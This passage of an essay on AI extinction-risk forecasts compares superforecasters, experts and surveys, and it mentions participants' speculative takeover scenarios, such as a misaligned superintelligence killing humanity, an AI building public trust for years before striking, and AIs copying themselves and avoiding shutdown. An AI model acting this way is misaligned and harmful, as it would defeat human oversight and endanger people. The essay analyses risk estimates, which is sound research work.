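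A definition can hide this reliance. Alexander divides AI-caused extinction into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, it is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. He notes that some early misaligned AIs will be too weak to do harm. If the second step refers only to the first misaligned AI capable of killing everyone, the third step is certain by definition. But someone still has to judge whether an AI with particular abilities could kill everyone, and knowing how to train it isn't enough to judge that.

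The concerned participants in the 2023 project also relied on evidence from other fields. Many started from the observation that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, often led to the extinction of large mammals. One lowered their estimate of AI risk after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared, which is a question for palaeontologists.

In a part of the conversation that required no machine learning, Wesley tried to find out whether this was where he and Blake, a sceptic, disagreed. He asked Blake to imagine that aliens far more intelligent than people arrived on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. If Blake thought people would survive, the two disagreed about whether a much greater intelligence wins. If the aliens would terrify him, the two disagreed about whether AI will be like the aliens. Blake said he didn't discount either possibility.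 The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving a lot of probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley wanted to know why people would be fine in 99 per cent of those outcomes.

But once someone grants that a superintelligence would probably win, their estimate of the total risk usually depends less on these other subjects than on the chance that people build one. So it matters a lot whether estimating that chance is really a technical question.

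### Whether anyone builds it is partly a social question

Soares's own case relies on judgements about institutions. For example, he expects competition to push companies to release unsafe AIs, and he expects people to waste a warning shot. His years of work on alignment give him no special authority on either point. Historians of arms control and people who have worked in regulatory agencies are at least as qualified to judge them.

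Several concerned participants in the 2023 project gave similar reasons. Riley argued that a company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each might consider its own risk acceptable, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). Economists use the same reasoning to explain pollution, and have studied what makes companies and countries cooperate to prevent it.

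Some of the concerned participants also changed their forecasts in response to political news. The project ran in April and May 2023, when governments and the public were starting to react to OpenAI's GPT-4. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three cited policy responses. One went from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research had come to seem more likely. All 11 said their estimates would fall if a forecasting question about future AI regulation resolved positively. Six sceptics said the same, and the other five said it would make no difference.

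The two groups also disagreed about whether powerful AI would be widely deployed. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2100 people will have developed such AI but not widely deployed it, perhaps because of its cost or a coordinated decision, while the median concerned participant gave a 4 per cent chance.

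How careful developers are matters more if alignment is hard. The table gives invented figures for the chance that they build a misaligned superintelligence.

| Developers | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 40% |
| Hurried | 10% | 95% |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the overall chance is 37 per cent. Learning whether alignment is easy or hard would move it to 6 or 68 per cent, and learning whether developers are careful or hurried would move it to 21 or 53 per cent. The technical question matters more in this example, but someone who knew only that alignment was hard still wouldn't know whether the chance was 40 or 95 per cent.

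Answers to the technical question can also affect the social one. One sceptic in the 2023 project said their forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were so high, since alarming forecasts make a serious response more likely. If that is right, adopting the researchers' estimates without checking whether they already account for this response might overstate the risk.

### Machine learning researchers disagree with one another

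Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out why their views differ so much (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

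The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each of five statements, and each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
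| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Most respondents thought that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, but they disagreed about more specific claims. The question of whether existing methods can produce AGI is as close to a pure machine learning question as any in the table, but the safety researchers leaned towards yes and the other two groups leaned towards no. So an outsider who wants to defer to the experts on it has to decide which ones to trust.

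The statement about turning AIs off comes closest to the decisive-capability argument. About a third of respondents agreed with it, so they presumably don't expect an AI that nobody could stop. But Field did not ask whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity or how likely extinction was, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents accept the argument. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey.

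Field's survey also suggests that "machine learning expert" covers people with quite different knowledge. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Most arguments that a misaligned AI would seek power rely on it, but 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and the paper's abstract mistakenly describes them as the only people who had "heard of" it. The safety researchers knew more about such ideas, but slightly less about standard machine learning concepts.

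Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, including warnings about AI and an ordinary news article, and none clearly changed people's views.

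Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt to help explain the divide. Some people take an engineering approach, starting from the faults of existing systems and asking which will get worse. Others take a philosophical approach, reasoning about what very advanced systems would be like in the limit. The decisive-capability argument is an example of the philosophical approach. Experience with existing systems is more useful for judging how long the path to a superintelligence is than for judging what would happen at the end of it.

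The same disagreement appears in larger surveys and among well-known individuals. Field cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of machine learning authors, in which roughly 40 per cent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10 per cent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, has put it below 1 per cent. Both work on AI, so ignorance of the subject can't explain why they disagree.

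### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They discussed threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Most of the prizes were for things like making persuasive arguments, predicting nearer events correctly and guessing what other participants would say, rather than for predicting extinction.

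The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

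The 3 per cent came from a mixed group of experts, not only machine learning researchers. McCluskey wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, but he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The organisers say that the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, as well as graduate students in synthetic biology and researchers at think tanks.

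In a later survey, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median forecast of AI-caused extinction rose to only 1 per cent, so doubts that AGI would arrive were not the main reason for their low figure. But the tournament had no question about superintelligence. The superforecasters may have thought that AGI would stay near human level, that people would align it, or that even a misaligned superintelligence would fail to kill nearly everyone. Only the last contradicts the idea that greater intelligence would overcome every later obstacle, and even that view is compatible with an AI taking control and leaving people alive.

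Alexander guessed that many superforecasters doubted that superintelligence would follow AGI by 2100. McCluskey thought that about half of their disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become. He would have preferred to discuss how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers spread people's attention over 59 questions.

Alexander had given AI a 33 per cent chance of causing extinction, but lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 per cent after considering the results. He felt some pressure to defer to so many experts and successful forecasters, but less after reading McCluskey's account of the arguments some of them had made.

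### Why the 2023 participants disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 project to find out why the gap had persisted. It chose participants who strongly disagreed, so the difference between their forecasts is little evidence of how common either view is. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

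Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI that took permanent control but left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. The final medians, 20 per cent among concerned participants and 0.12 per cent among sceptics, are therefore closer to estimates of extinction than of disempowerment. Individual estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 per cent among the concerned and from 0.0001 to 2 per cent among the sceptics.

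Lack of discussion doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their written disagreements were mostly about how soon AI would far exceed people, how likely it was to have goals that led to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and whether people would respond adequately. Under the decisive-capability argument, a large enough lead in ability would settle the last two questions.

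Some concerned participants gave superhuman ability as a reason to expect this. Ume wrote that a superintelligence might use a hundred strategies at once, and that people's failure to think of enough ways to kill everyone was not reassuring. Pascal expected an AI to spend years building up the economy and winning public favour, until few people lived anywhere hard to reach. Vincent thought an AI might not need to be vastly superhuman, because one that was excellent at hacking and could copy itself might be able to wipe out humanity even if it was worse than people at many other things.

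The sceptics replied that being able to think of a plan is different from being able to carry it out. Gus doubted that computing power mattered as much for the logistics of killing everyone as it did for devising new methods. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that is accessible only by air or sea. She thought the town would almost certainly survive if most of the world collapsed. Pascal's scenario is an answer to this example, but it requires the AI to keep people's trust for years.

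Both groups also argued from how people respond to threats. Riley cited the world's close calls with nuclear war, its weak response to climate change and regulators' tendency to act only after something has gone wrong. The sceptics expected developers, governments and ethical hackers to test powerful systems thoroughly. James compared people to the cells of an immune system and expected them to use other AIs to search for misaligned ones.

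Doubts about killing the last survivors seem to explain only part of the gap between the groups' forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 32 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within five years, and the median sceptic gave 1 per cent. Dividing each group's figure for existential catastrophe by its figure for mass death gives about 63 per cent for the concerned group and 12 per cent for the sceptics. The groups differed about fivefold on whether mass death would lead to existential catastrophe, but 32-fold on whether AI would cause mass death. The comparison is rough because the medians may belong to different people and a collapse could take longer than five years.

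Nearly all of them expected powerful AI. The median sceptic put the chance of it by 2100 at 90 per cent, slightly above the concerned group's 88 per cent. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought AI would struggle with robotics and with a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They doubted both that AI would soon be vastly superhuman and that great cognitive ability would quickly bring power over the physical world. Better knowledge of machine learning might resolve the first doubt, but the second also depends on factories, supply chains and governments.

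Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. The median sceptic said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts.

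Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. All eight concerned participants who answered said this would lower their own estimates, while most of the nine sceptics said it would make no difference. The sceptics would have learned more if superforecasters had changed their minds. Each group trusted its own experts, so they disagreed partly about who the right experts were.

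Some of the answers were also unstable. The concerned participants were asked how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median answer after about ten minutes was that catastrophe would become much more likely, but when they had about an hour, it was that catastrophe would become less likely. One participant put the chance of extinction after such events at 90 per cent, and another put it at 6 per cent. These forecasts are therefore an uncertain guide to how much warning shots would help.

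### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were open for 214 days on average, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project still thought their verdict was a strong signal. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader wrote, and one that fails to persuade smart people with good records probably isn't good enough to be an exception. The reader would have felt differently if the superforecasters had all moved to 1 or 2 per cent.

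The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in their 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The experts, however, predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, though both groups underestimated it. The Longterm Wiki page *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI progress that occurred, against 24.6 per cent for the experts. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

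This record is a reason to trust the AI experts somewhat more about how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to prefer their 3 per cent for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, because someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress may still be wrong about what a superintelligence could do. But if forecasters keep underestimating progress, they may also underestimate the chance that AI will far surpass people this century.

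In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, which it surveys about once a month. The remaining question is partly social, so this mix of experts suits it better than a panel of only machine learning researchers would.

More of the 2022 questions will resolve by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers say they will then be able to test whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about existential risk. If the most accurate forecasters were also the most worried, that would be evidence for taking the high estimates more seriously. But the questions cover events that can happen by 2030, and none can test how well anyone predicts a conflict with a superintelligence.
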